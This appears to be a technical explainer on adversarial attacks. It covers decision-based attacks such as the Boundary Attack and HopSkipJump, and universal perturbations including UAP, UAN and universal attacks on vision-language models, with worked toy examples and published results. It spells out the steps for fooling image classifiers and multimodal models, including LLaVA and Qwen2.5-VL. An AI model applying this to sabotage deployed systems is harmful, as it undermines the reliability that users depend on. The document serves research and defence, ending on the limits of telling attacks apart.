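Ambati and colleagues classify five attacks as decision-based. Four are ordinary image corruptions: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, salt-and-pepper noise and reduced contrast. Only the fifth, the Boundary Attack, searches for a small perturbation. All five need only the model's predicted labels, but the corruptions have almost nothing else in common with the Boundary Attack.

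### Corruptions that grow until the label changes

To turn a corruption into an attack, the attacker raises its strength until the label changes. The victim model's answers determine when to stop, but they have no influence on the direction of the perturbation:

- Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel, so its direction is random.
- Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and a stronger version changes more of them.
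- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so most of the change falls on edges.
- Contrast reduction moves every pixel towards mid-grey by the same fraction, so the perturbation is a faint negative of the image.

Blur and contrast reduction can't change the four-pixel model's grey image, because its pixels are all mid-grey already. Salt-and-pepper noise succeeds at once if it happens to turn the first pixel black, which lowers the score by 1.5. Turning two of the other pixels black lowers it by only 1.0, which is not enough.

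Suppose the attacker draws the Gaussian noise (−0.8, +0.6, −1.0, +0.4) and scales it up from zero. The score reaches zero at half strength, where the perturbation is (−0.4, +0.3, −0.5, +0.2). Its length is 0.735, about twice the minimum of 0.346. Much of that length is wasted because brightening the second and fourth pixels raises the score, and darkening the first and third has to offset the increase.

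The more pixels an image has, the larger random noise must be, relative to the minimum perturbation, to cross the boundary. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the boundary normal is typically about 1/√d, so noise must be about √d times as long as the minimum perturbation to cross a flat boundary. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the factor is nearly 400. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. This is a crude estimate, since a real classifier has many boundaries and noise may cross a closer one. But Brendel and colleagues also describe the perturbations from a search along a random direction as very visible and "orders of magnitude larger" than those of typical attacks.

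### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack starts with a large perturbation that already works, and shrinks it:

1. Start from a misclassified image. In the untargeted version this is uniform random noise, redrawn until the model gives a wrong label. In the targeted version it is an image of the target class.
2. Draw a random step whose length is a set fraction of the distance to the original image. Project the result onto a sphere around the original, so that the distance stays the same.
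3. If the label is still wrong, move a little towards the original and query the model again. Keep the new point if its label is wrong, and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Adjust both step sizes and repeat from step 2.

The adjustment relies on the fact that if the boundary is roughly flat on the scale of the random step, about half of such steps stay on the misclassified side. The attack shortens the random steps when far fewer than half stay there and lengthens them when half or more do. It also shortens the inward step if it fails too often. Near the minimum, almost any inward move restores the original label, so the inward step shrinks towards zero and the attack ends.

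An attack could start from the noise perturbation above, (−0.4, +0.3, −0.5, +0.2). A random step might lead to (−0.5, +0.2, −0.5, 0), which has the same length, 0.735, but a score of −0.6. The attack can now move up to a third of the way towards the grey image before the label returns to A, which would shorten the perturbation to (−0.33, +0.13, −0.33, 0), with a length of 0.490. A random step in the opposite direction would have restored label A, so the attack would have discarded it.

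Brendel and colleagues compared the median squared length of the perturbations with those of other attacks. The square roots of the ratios show how long the Boundary Attack's perturbations were relative to the others:

| Untargeted comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Inception-v3 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
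| Relative to Carlini-Wagner | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The second row is less impressive than it looks, because the Carlini-Wagner attack ran with its default settings and did worse than DeepFool everywhere except on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner had found that their attack did better than DeepFool. In the targeted comparison, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were 5% to 32% longer than Carlini-Wagner's.

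To get these results on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1,200,000 forward passes per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes and Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 of each. But the Boundary Attack also works where gradients are useless. On an MNIST network trained with defensive distillation, FGSM failed completely, while the Boundary Attack's perturbations were only about 8% longer than on the ordinary network.

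Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack ten times on one image. The ten perturbations settled into two distinct patterns of similar length. So with enough queries most of the randomness disappears, but chance still determines where on the boundary the attack ends.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every rejected step, although rejections also help locate the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the rejections too. Each round of the attack has three parts.

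The attack runs a **binary search** along the line between the current misclassified image and the original, repeatedly halving the interval until it finds a point x just on the misclassified side of the boundary.

**Estimate of the normal.** It sends n probes x + h·uᵢ, where each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1 and h is a small distance. Let φᵢ be +1 if the label of the probe is wrong and −1 if it is the original label. The estimate is the average of the directions, each with the sign of its answer:

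v = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φₙuₙ) / n

Directions that lead into the misclassified region count positively and the others negatively, so v tends to point along the boundary normal, away from the original label. Since x is never exactly on the boundary, one outcome may be more common than the other. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average of the φᵢ from each φᵢ. The first round uses 100 probes, and round t uses 100√t.

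The attack steps from x in the direction of v. It first tries a step of length D/√t, where D is the current distance to the original, and halves the length until the model misclassifies the new point. The next round's binary search then moves that point back towards the original. In the L-infinity version, the step follows the sign of v.

Suppose the attack on the four-pixel model starts again from (−0.4, +0.3, −0.5, +0.2) and uses four probes that change one pixel each, brightening the first and third and darkening the second and fourth. The model labels the brightened images A and the darkened ones B, so v points along −(1, 1, 1, 1). The true direction is −(3, 1, 1, 1), which is 30 degrees away, because a label shows which way a pixel moves the score but not by how much. The first step has length 0.735 and takes two pixels below black, so the attack clips them to black. Binary search then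 shrinks the perturbation to −(0.27, 0.04, 0.27, 0.09), which has length 0.392.

Chen and colleagues proved that the angle between the perturbation and the boundary normal shrinks to zero if the gradients are exact and the boundary is smooth. The smallest perturbation is also perpendicular to the boundary where it ends, but so can be a longer one that ends on a different part of the boundary.

They then compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 as the victim model. The table gives the median L2 length of the untargeted perturbations:

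| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

The median that Brendel and colleagues reported for the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 corresponds to a length of about 0.12. The images and possibly the network's weights were different, but most of the gap between 2.71 and 0.12 must come from the difference in the number of queries.

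HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues describe its untargeted version as comparable to Carlini-Wagner after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the Carlini-Wagner figure they use, 0.96, is for the harder targeted task. Carlini and Wagner's own untargeted average, on another network, was a third of that. The targeted version of HopSkipJump did not match 0.96 within 25,000 queries. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it matched Carlini-Wagner's 0.33 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

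### The angle between a short perturbation and the shortest

A perturbation can be nearly as short as the minimum and still point in a noticeably different direction. Let m be the minimum perturbation for a flat boundary, and p any other perturbation that ends on that boundary. Their difference, r = p − m, runs along the boundary, and m is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, ‖p‖² = ‖m‖² + ‖r‖². If p is ρ times as long as m, then:

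angle between p and m = arccos(1/ρ)

‖r‖ = ‖m‖ · √(ρ² − 1)

The vector r is the *residue*: the part of the perturbation that does nothing to change the label.

| Length relative to minimum (ρ) | Angle from minimum | Residue relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 8° | 0.14 |
| 1.05 | 18° | 0.32 |
| 1.25 | 37° | 0.75 |
| 2 | 60° | 1.73 |
| 10 | 84° | 9.95 |

An attacker who only wants a small perturbation has little reason to remove the last 5% of excess length, but a perturbation 5% longer than the minimum still contains a residue about a third as long as the minimum itself. Two runs of the same attack can produce perturbations that differ more from each other than from the minimum. In high dimensions, independent random residues are almost at right angles, so the cosine between the two perturbations is about 1/(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their lengths relative to the minimum. Two perturbations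 that are each 1.25 times as long as the minimum would be about 50 degrees apart.

If DeepFool had found the true minimum on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's ratio of 1.15 would mean that its perturbation was about 30 degrees away from that minimum. The real angle is probably larger, because DeepFool's perturbations tend to be longer than necessary.

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) uses the same right triangle in an attack. The attack draws a semicircle on the side of the estimated normal, with its diameter running from the original image to the current boundary point, and searches along it for the boundary. Any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so if the boundary is flat, the line from the original image to the point where the boundary crosses the semicircle is perpendicular to the boundary. That point is therefore the nearest boundary point in the plane of the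 semicircle. It may not be the nearest overall, because the plane depends on an imperfect estimate of the normal.

The formula is less reliable where the boundary curves. Reza and colleagues traced boundaries for a handful of images and found low curvature for untargeted attacks, but high curvature and a narrow misclassified region for targeted ones. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) measured the same difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even when boundaries are flat, the formula applies to only one at a time. Two boundaries can be almost equally close in completely different directions, as the two patterns in the repeated Boundary Attack suggest.

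The results of Reza and colleagues give a rough idea of the angles in practice. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, and their own attack, CGBA, reached a median perturbation length of 0.59 after 20,000 queries. The angles below are calculated as if 0.59 were the minimum length and the boundary were flat. The true minimum is presumably smaller, which would make the angles larger.

| Queries | HopSkipJump length | Angle | CGBA length | Angle |
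|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.42 | 87° | 6.03 | 84° |
| 5,000 | 3.76 | 81° | 1.44 | 66° |
| 10,000 | 2.49 | 76° | 0.86 | 47° |
| 20,000 | 1.79 | 71° | 0.59 | – |

At 1,000 queries, both perturbations are nearly all residue. HopSkipJump's perturbations are also much longer than those Chen and colleagues reported for the same architecture, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

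### What remains when the queries run out

A HopSkipJump perturbation is a weighted sum of the starting perturbation and all the steps since. Every binary search scales the whole sum down, so the oldest parts shrink the most. If the attack stops early, the perturbation still contains traces of the starting image and errors from the estimates of the boundary's normal.

Those errors are large. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive the expected squared cosine between a true gradient in d dimensions and an estimate from the signs of q probes at right angles to one another:

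(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

HopSkipJump's random probes are close enough to perpendicular to one another that the formula is a useful guide. With 100 probes in 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is typically about 0.02, which is an angle of about 89 degrees. Reducing the angle to 60 degrees would take about 59,000 probes. Even with one probe per dimension, it would still be 37 degrees, because each probe gives only a sign. The attack still makes progress because the small useful parts of the estimates add up over many rounds, while the random parts largely cancel.

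Sun measured a smaller error, but only within the two-dimensional plane that the attack searches. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 48 degrees with 10 initial probes to 38 degrees with 40.

The four-pixel model shows the residue directly. Each perturbation below ends on the boundary:

| Stage | Perturbation | Length | Angle from minimum | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled noise | (−0.40, +0.30, −0.50, +0.20) | 0.735 | 62° | (−0.10, +0.40, −0.40, +0.30) |
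| Boundary Attack, one successful round | (−0.33, +0.13, −0.33, 0) | 0.490 | 45° | (−0.03, +0.23, −0.23, +0.10) |
| HopSkipJump, one round | (−0.27, −0.04, −0.27, −0.09) | 0.392 | 28° | (+0.03, +0.06, −0.17, +0.01) |
| Minimum | (−0.30, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10) | 0.346 | 0° | 0 |

The noise happened to darken the third pixel most. After one round of HopSkipJump, that pixel is still as dark as the first, although it influences the score only a third as much. Different noise would have left a different pixel too dark. With more queries, the leftover noise shrinks towards zero, and the perturbation approaches the one that the Carlini-Wagner attack finds from the gradient.

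In a targeted attack, the starting image is a photograph of the target class, so stopping early leaves a faint copy of it in the adversarial image. HopSkipJump's targeted perturbations on ImageNet had a median length of 71.99 after 1,000 queries and 10.95 after 20,000. Brendel and colleagues started a targeted Boundary Attack from a picture of a Dalmatian and could see no trace of the dog after about 10,000 queries.

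The residue's texture depends on the patterns used to build the probes. Reza and colleagues use low-frequency patterns with a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction. This leaves 9,408 dimensions to search instead of 150,528, and should make the residue smooth and blotchy rather than grainy. Lowering the resolution further eventually reduces accuracy. In a test on 100 images with 10,000 queries, the median perturbation length was 0.88 at a quarter of the resolution and 1.41 at a twelfth.

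### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks need fewer queries, partly because they bring in information from outside the victim model. Xu and colleagues search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. Their basic attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to the search, and a second version, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models. The table gives mean L2 lengths for untargeted attacks on an Inception-v4 network with ImageNet images:

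| Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitute models | 9.91 | 3.05 |

At 2,000 queries, momentum alone did not shorten the perturbation, but the substitute models cut its length by more than three quarters. PARS-OPT is decision-based only with respect to the victim model, because it also uses the substitutes' gradients. Its residue probably includes errors in those gradients as well as random noise, so it may look more like the output of a gradient-based attack.

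*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a targeted attack for the L-infinity norm that changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. The attack takes its first pattern of signs from the difference between the original and an altered image of the target class. It uses a single query to check whether that pattern works, and tries another pattern if it doesn't. Then it flips blocks of signs, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. The search stops when the change per pixel is within a set limit or the queries run out.

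With 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images within a limit of 0.03, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, with a much looser limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% and HopSkipJump on 35.5%. GuidedRay's successful attacks took a median of about 1,300 queries on CIFAR-10 and 645 on ImageNet.

Apart from the effects of clipping, a histogram of a GuidedRay perturbation has the same two spikes as one from FGSM. The errors that the search leaves are wrong signs. On the grey image, the pattern (−, −, −, +) needs a change of 0.3 per pixel to reach the boundary, and flipping the last sign reduces this to 0.2. If the queries run out before that flip, the fourth pixel is brighter when it should be darker, but it changes by the same amount as the others.

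GuidedRay takes its block search from an earlier attack, RayS, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also uses RayS's objective. Other attacks search outside pixel space. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a search over the compact internal code of a generative model, which then decodes the result into an image. An error in the code passes through the decoder, so it would appear as a slight change in texture or content, without the pixel noise that older attacks leave.

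## Universal perturbations: one change for many images

An attacker cannot tailor a universal perturbation to any one image, so the perturbation has to exploit something the victim model does the same way for most images.

### The UAP algorithm

UAP builds its perturbation v from a set of sample images. The attacker chooses a budget ξ and a target *fooling rate*, the share of images whose label changes when v is added. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then works as follows:

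1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If the victim model already gives x + v a different label from x, move on.
3. If the label still holds, use DeepFool to find a short extra step Δv that takes x + v across the decision boundary.
4. Add Δv to v, and project the result back to the budget, as PGD does.
5. After each pass over the set, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

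In the four-pixel model, plain images with every pixel at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 have scores of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, so all three have label A. Leaving aside the overshoot, the DeepFool step for the first image is −(0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). With that step added, the second image still has a score of 0.6 and needs the same step again, and so does the third. After one pass v is −(0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), and any vector just beyond it in the same direction flips all three labels. (In the darkest image the first pixel stops at black, but the score still falls to −1.05.)

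This v has a length of 0.52. Under an L2 budget of 0.4, the projection would shorten it to 0.4, and it would then lower the score by about 1.39, which is enough for the first two images but not the third.

An L-infinity budget changes the perturbation's pattern as well as its length. Suppose no pixel may change by more than 0.25 and the attacker must fool all three images. The first pixel reaches its limit during the first pass, so later steps can only darken the others. By the fourth pass v is −(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the same pattern FGSM would give, although every step came from DeepFool. The third image still has label A, and without a limit on the number of passes the algorithm would never stop.

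Adding v pushes images of class B further from the decision boundary. For example, a plain image with pixels at 0.2 has a score of −0.6, and flipping its label would take the opposite vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that a single vector can therefore fool a linear model on only half the images when there are two equally common classes. This limit rises with more classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a vector that sent every image to the same label would fool the model on 99.9% of them.

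### Fooling rates and transfer

The first experiments used 10,000 ImageNet training images to build each perturbation and 50,000 other images to test it. L-infinity perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. L2 perturbations could have a length of at most 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. The last column shows the results of testing each L-infinity perturbation on the five networks it was not built for.

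| Network | Fooling rate, L2 | Fooling rate, L-infinity | On the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

These networks all date from 2015 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They did show that one faint pattern could change most labels and keep much of its effect on a network the attacker had never used. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, about one for every two classes, still changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new images.

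Shuffling the sample images produced different perturbations. Five of them for GoogLeNet looked alike, but no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1, so their directions in input space were nearly at right angles. This variety makes universal perturbations hard to defend against by retraining. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images carrying any of ten universal perturbations, which lowered the share of images fooled by a newly computed one from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%, no improvement on the first.

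### UAN: a network that generates perturbations

UAN, the other universal attack in the dataset of Ambati and colleagues, comes from *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* by Hayes and Danezis (2017). They train a generator network that turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation the size of an image. The generator never receives the image being attacked, so it has to learn patterns that work on images in general.

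In each training step, the attacker scales the generator's output to the current size limit, adds it to a batch of images, clips the result to the valid range and runs the victim model. The loss for an image x with original label y is:

max( log p_y(x + δ) − max{log pᵢ(x + δ) : i ≠ y}, −κ ) + α · ‖δ‖

Here p stands for the victim model's probabilities. The attacker backpropagates this loss through the victim model, whose weights stay fixed, and updates the generator. The softmax's shared denominator cancels in the difference of logarithms, so the first term is the Carlini-Wagner penalty on raw scores. The second term favours small perturbations. The size limit starts at, for example, a tenth of the budget and rises whenever training stalls. UAN therefore has a fixed budget but also favours perturbations that stay below it.

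The next table gives the victim model's error rate on attacked ImageNet images that neither attack had used. These rates include images that the model gets wrong even without an attack, so they are not quite fooling rates.

| Victim model | UAN, L-infinity | UAP, L-infinity | UAN, L2 | UAP, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 84.6% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.1% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
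| Inception-v3 | 77.1% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.1% |

On unseen images, UAN outperformed UAP under L-infinity on all six networks that Hayes and Danezis tested (three on ImageNet and three on CIFAR-10). Under L2, UAP did better on four of the six, so their claim that UAN consistently outperforms UAP holds only under L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, UAN's perturbations caused error rates of 67–85% on the network they were trained against and 51–68% on the other two.

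Different random inputs give different perturbations, although the variety may be limited. *NAG* (2017), a later paper with its own generator network, criticizes earlier methods for learning very similar perturbations whatever the order of the data, and tries to model the whole distribution of perturbations that fool a classifier. That claim of similarity is hard to reconcile with the cosines below 0.1 for UAP, unless the perturbations are similar in texture, with the same motifs in different places.

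### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

UAP and UAN both work towards a change of label. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignore labels altogether and try to disturb one of the victim model's hidden layers as much as possible. They use the layer's *Jacobian* J(x), the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel. A small perturbation v changes the layer's output by about J(x)v, so they look for:

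maximise ‖J(x₁)v‖_q^q + … + ‖J(x_b)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖_p = ξ

The sum runs over a batch of b images. The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector, and with p = q = 2 it is the ordinary leading singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked together. For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. The attack uses automatic differentiation to multiply vectors by this matrix and its transpose without forming either one. It starts with some vector and repeats the two multiplications in turn, adjusting for the two norms between them.

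When p is infinity, each round ends by taking the sign of every entry. Every pixel therefore changes by exactly +ξ or −ξ, apart from clipping, so the perturbation has the same two-spike histogram as one from FGSM. FGSM is a special case of this method, with a single image and the loss in place of the hidden layer.

With 64 images and the same L-infinity budget of 10 levels, Khrulkov and Oseledets' method gave fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50 when using the best layers. These rates are well below those for UAP with 10,000 images, but the method needs far less data. On VGG-19, it reached about 60% in roughly a minute with 32 images, while UAP reached roughly 20% in about ten minutes with 128 images.

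The perturbation from VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than those networks' own perturbations did. Perturbations built from layers near the input tended to work best, and the strongest patterns resembled edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that most image networks learn to detect edges early on, so false edges can disrupt any of them. A larger disturbance did not always raise the fooling rate. One deeper layer of VGG-19 had a singular value four times that of the best layer but a fooling rate of 52%.

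*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) builds on this method. Universal attacks can also work without gradients. Wu and colleagues list a decision-based one, DUAttack, which finds its pattern by random search with momentum.

### Boundary normals with a shared subspace

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with a length of about 2,000 fooled 85% of ImageNet images, while random noise of the same length fooled only 10%. Noise has to be roughly 20,000 long to fool most images. If the boundary normals at different images pointed in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about that long too, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for what the normals have in common.

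Researchers computed the shortest perturbation to the boundary for each image in a set, scaled it to length 1 and made the result, a normal to the boundary, a column of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly its columns line up along each of several perpendicular directions. In the four-pixel model all the normals are parallel, so one singular value is positive and the rest are zero. The values for CaffeNet's normals fell quickly, whereas those for random columns decline slowly. Most of each CaffeNet normal therefore lies in a *low-dimensional subspace*, the space spanned by a small number of directions.

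A random vector of length 2,000, drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 directions, fooled nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace.

A rough calculation shows why. In a 100-dimensional subspace, the cosine between a random vector and a given direction is typically about 0.1, compared with 0.003 in the full space of about 150,000 dimensions. The noise figure implies that a typical image is about 50 from its boundary (20,000 divided by the square root of 150,000). If the boundary's normal lies in the subspace, a random vector of length 2,000 from that subspace moves the image about 200 along the normal. That is far enough to cross the boundary, but half the time the image moves away from it. If boundaries were flat and only the nearest one were within reach, the fooling rate therefore could not go much above 50%. The 38% rate is consistent with this limit, but UAP's 85%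 is well above it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the difference to the algorithm, which chooses a direction within the subspace instead of drawing one at random. Their later analysis found that this does not fully explain the difference.

### Shared curvature

The 2017 analysis begins with a theorem for flat boundaries. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from its boundary and the normals to these boundaries lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v, with length proportional to √m, such that for most images either adding or subtracting v changes the label. If m is small, v can be much shorter than the random noise needed to change labels. But the sign can differ from image to image, whereas a universal perturbation must be the same for all of them. In deep networks m is also typically larger than the number of classes, so the theorem guarantees only a rather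 long vector.

Curved decision boundaries can let one perturbation, with either sign, change the labels of two images whose gradients point in opposite directions. For example, let a and b be changes to two input values in each image. The first image changes label where 1 − a − b² reaches zero, and the second where 1 + a − b² does. The gradients at the original images point in opposite directions along a, so a small change in a alone moves one image towards its boundary and the other away. A change in b slightly above 1 or slightly below −1 flips both labels, even though the gradient for b is zero at both starting points. Both boundaries bend towards their images along b, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call positive curvature.

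To find such directions in LeNet, a small real network, they averaged the second derivatives of its boundary near 100 CIFAR-10 images and kept the most positively curved directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that noise would need. UAP did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did clearly worse on the same network. This is the best evidence that curvature matters, and not just the alignment of normals.

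The curved subspace also explains why there are many different universal perturbations, since two random vectors from it are nearly at right angles and both work as universal perturbations. Retraining against a few of them leaves the others available. LeNet and a second network shared part of the subspace, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between networks. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still cites the simpler account, based on normals to the decision boundary, as the explanation for universal perturbations.

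### Dominant labels and perturbations as features

Neither subspace predicts which labels the fooled images will get. For each ImageNet class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that GoogLeNet gave most of its images after the attack. The classes fell into separate groups, and most classes in each group ended up with the same label. UAP does not target these *dominant labels*. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that they occupy large regions of input space.

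Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, propose that the victim model responds to the perturbation as it would to an object, and to the image as little more than background noise. They test this by giving the model three inputs: the image alone, the perturbation alone and their sum. Each produces a list of 1,000 class scores. If the scores for the sum correlate better with those for the perturbation than with those for the image, the perturbation has more influence on the output.

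They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 cases the sum kept the label of one of the two, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation. They then made a universal perturbation that pushes images towards the label "sea lion" on VGG-19. When added to a photograph, it dominated almost completely, and the correlation with the photograph's own scores fell close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, but less strongly. A PGD perturbation made for that one photograph did not dominate. The network responded to it on its own as it would to noise, and it changed the label only in combination with its photograph. The main plots all use a single photograph, which is weak support for a general claim.

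The transfer results are stronger evidence. If photographs are only background, the attacker should not need the victim model's training data. Zhang and colleagues found that other photo collections worked almost as well. The "sea lion" perturbation made with one of them caused 50–83% of ImageNet images to be labeled "sea lion", depending on the network. But plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the content of the photographs must matter to some extent.

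A perturbation that made one network predict "sea lion" could still change labels on another network, but rarely to "sea lion". One made on ResNet-152 changed 55% of labels on VGG-16 but produced "sea lion" on only 1.6% of images. The targeted label transferred to any real extent only between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, at 14% in one direction and 45% in the other.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) had already connected features with curvature in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, where they computed the most curved directions separately for each class. Moving along a positively curved direction for "frog" raised the frog score of nearly every image in much the same way. For example, the network classified an image of a deer with faint diamond stripes as a frog. Adding or subtracting the pattern had a similar effect, just as b works with either sign in the example above.

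Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along the most curved directions. In many cases the network could classify nearly as well as before with a fairly small number of these directions, while the flattest directions were of little use. The network is sensitive along the curved directions because it relies on them to recognise objects.

Shared geometry explains why a short universal vector exists, why a few hundred images can be enough to find one, and why so many such vectors exist. The feature account explains why fooled images tend to get the same few labels and why an attacker can choose the label. In the four-pixel model the two accounts are the same, since (3, 1, 1, 1) is both the normal at every image and the only feature the model uses.

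### Universal attacks on vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which take images and text together. Many of these models use an image encoder from CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, in a common space. An encoder has no list of labels, and therefore no decision boundary to cross, so the attacker tries to move the embedding of the attacked image away from that of the original.

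Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, compute a universal perturbation using a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders. At each step the attack picks a few encoders, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least and those it has rarely picked before. It averages their losses over a batch of images and takes a PGD step of 0.5/255, keeping the perturbation within 12/255. Perturbations made with larger pools transferred better, and they worked on encoders outside the pool and on tasks such as captioning and answering questions about images.

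Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, target particular parts of the encoder, mainly the "value" vectors, which carry the content that attention layers pass between patches of the image. When they targeted these vectors in the middle layers, one perturbation succeeded on 93.6% of classification attempts with LLaVA-1.5, 93.7% with InstructBLIP and 96.0% with Qwen2.5-VL. Targeting them in every layer gave 21.8%, 40.5% and 88.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the weakness is concentrated in the middle layers. The results show this clearly for the first two models but much less clearly for Qwen2.5-VL, where many other targets also gave around 90%. The perturbation also transferred between models with the same image encoder but different language models.

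Transfer between different designs is less reliable. In *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024), universal attacks on matching images with captions succeeded 93–98% of the time on the model they were built for and 40–85% of the time on others. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a universal change to the text by consistently substituting a replacement word. *LAMP* (2026) targets models that take several images at once and reports 70% success against one published defence. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), traces the common weakness to the shared representation, which developers want to serve every prompt and task. A pattern that disrupts this representation can therefore work without the attacker knowing what the user will ask.

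## What makes the outputs of two attacks separable

Two attacks can build their perturbations differently and still produce images that nobody could tell apart. How well a defender can identify which attack produced an image depends on how often each attack would produce that image.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose half of a set of attacked images come from attack A and half from attack B. Write P(x) for the probability that attack A outputs the image x, and Q(x) for the same probability under attack B. The best possible attack classifier names whichever attack is likelier to have produced the image it receives. Its accuracy is:

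½ · Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ + ½ · TV(P, Q)

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

TV is the *total variation distance*. It is 0 if each image is equally likely to come from either attack, and 1 if no image could come from both. Two attacks are *separable* if this distance is above zero. The formula gives the highest accuracy any classifier can reach in telling them apart.

For example, suppose the defender can see only the largest change to any pixel, in whole brightness levels:

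| Largest change | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Attack B | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The distance is ½ · (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, so a classifier's accuracy can be at most 70%. The best classifier answers "A" at level one and "B" at level four, and can only guess at levels two and three.

Processing the image cannot raise this ceiling, because a classifier that filters an image before deciding is still a classifier of the original image. But processing can lower it. If a filter made one-level and four-level changes look the same, each attack would fall in the merged group half the time, and the ceiling would drop to 50%. Merging two-level and three-level changes would not lower the ceiling.

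Saving an image to a file is also a processing step, because it usually rounds pixel values to whole brightness levels. In the four-pixel model, DeepFool's overshoot makes its perturbation 2% longer than Carlini-Wagner's, so exact pixel values would separate the two attacks perfectly. On ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner's changes average well under one brightness level, so rounding would erase most of a 2% difference.

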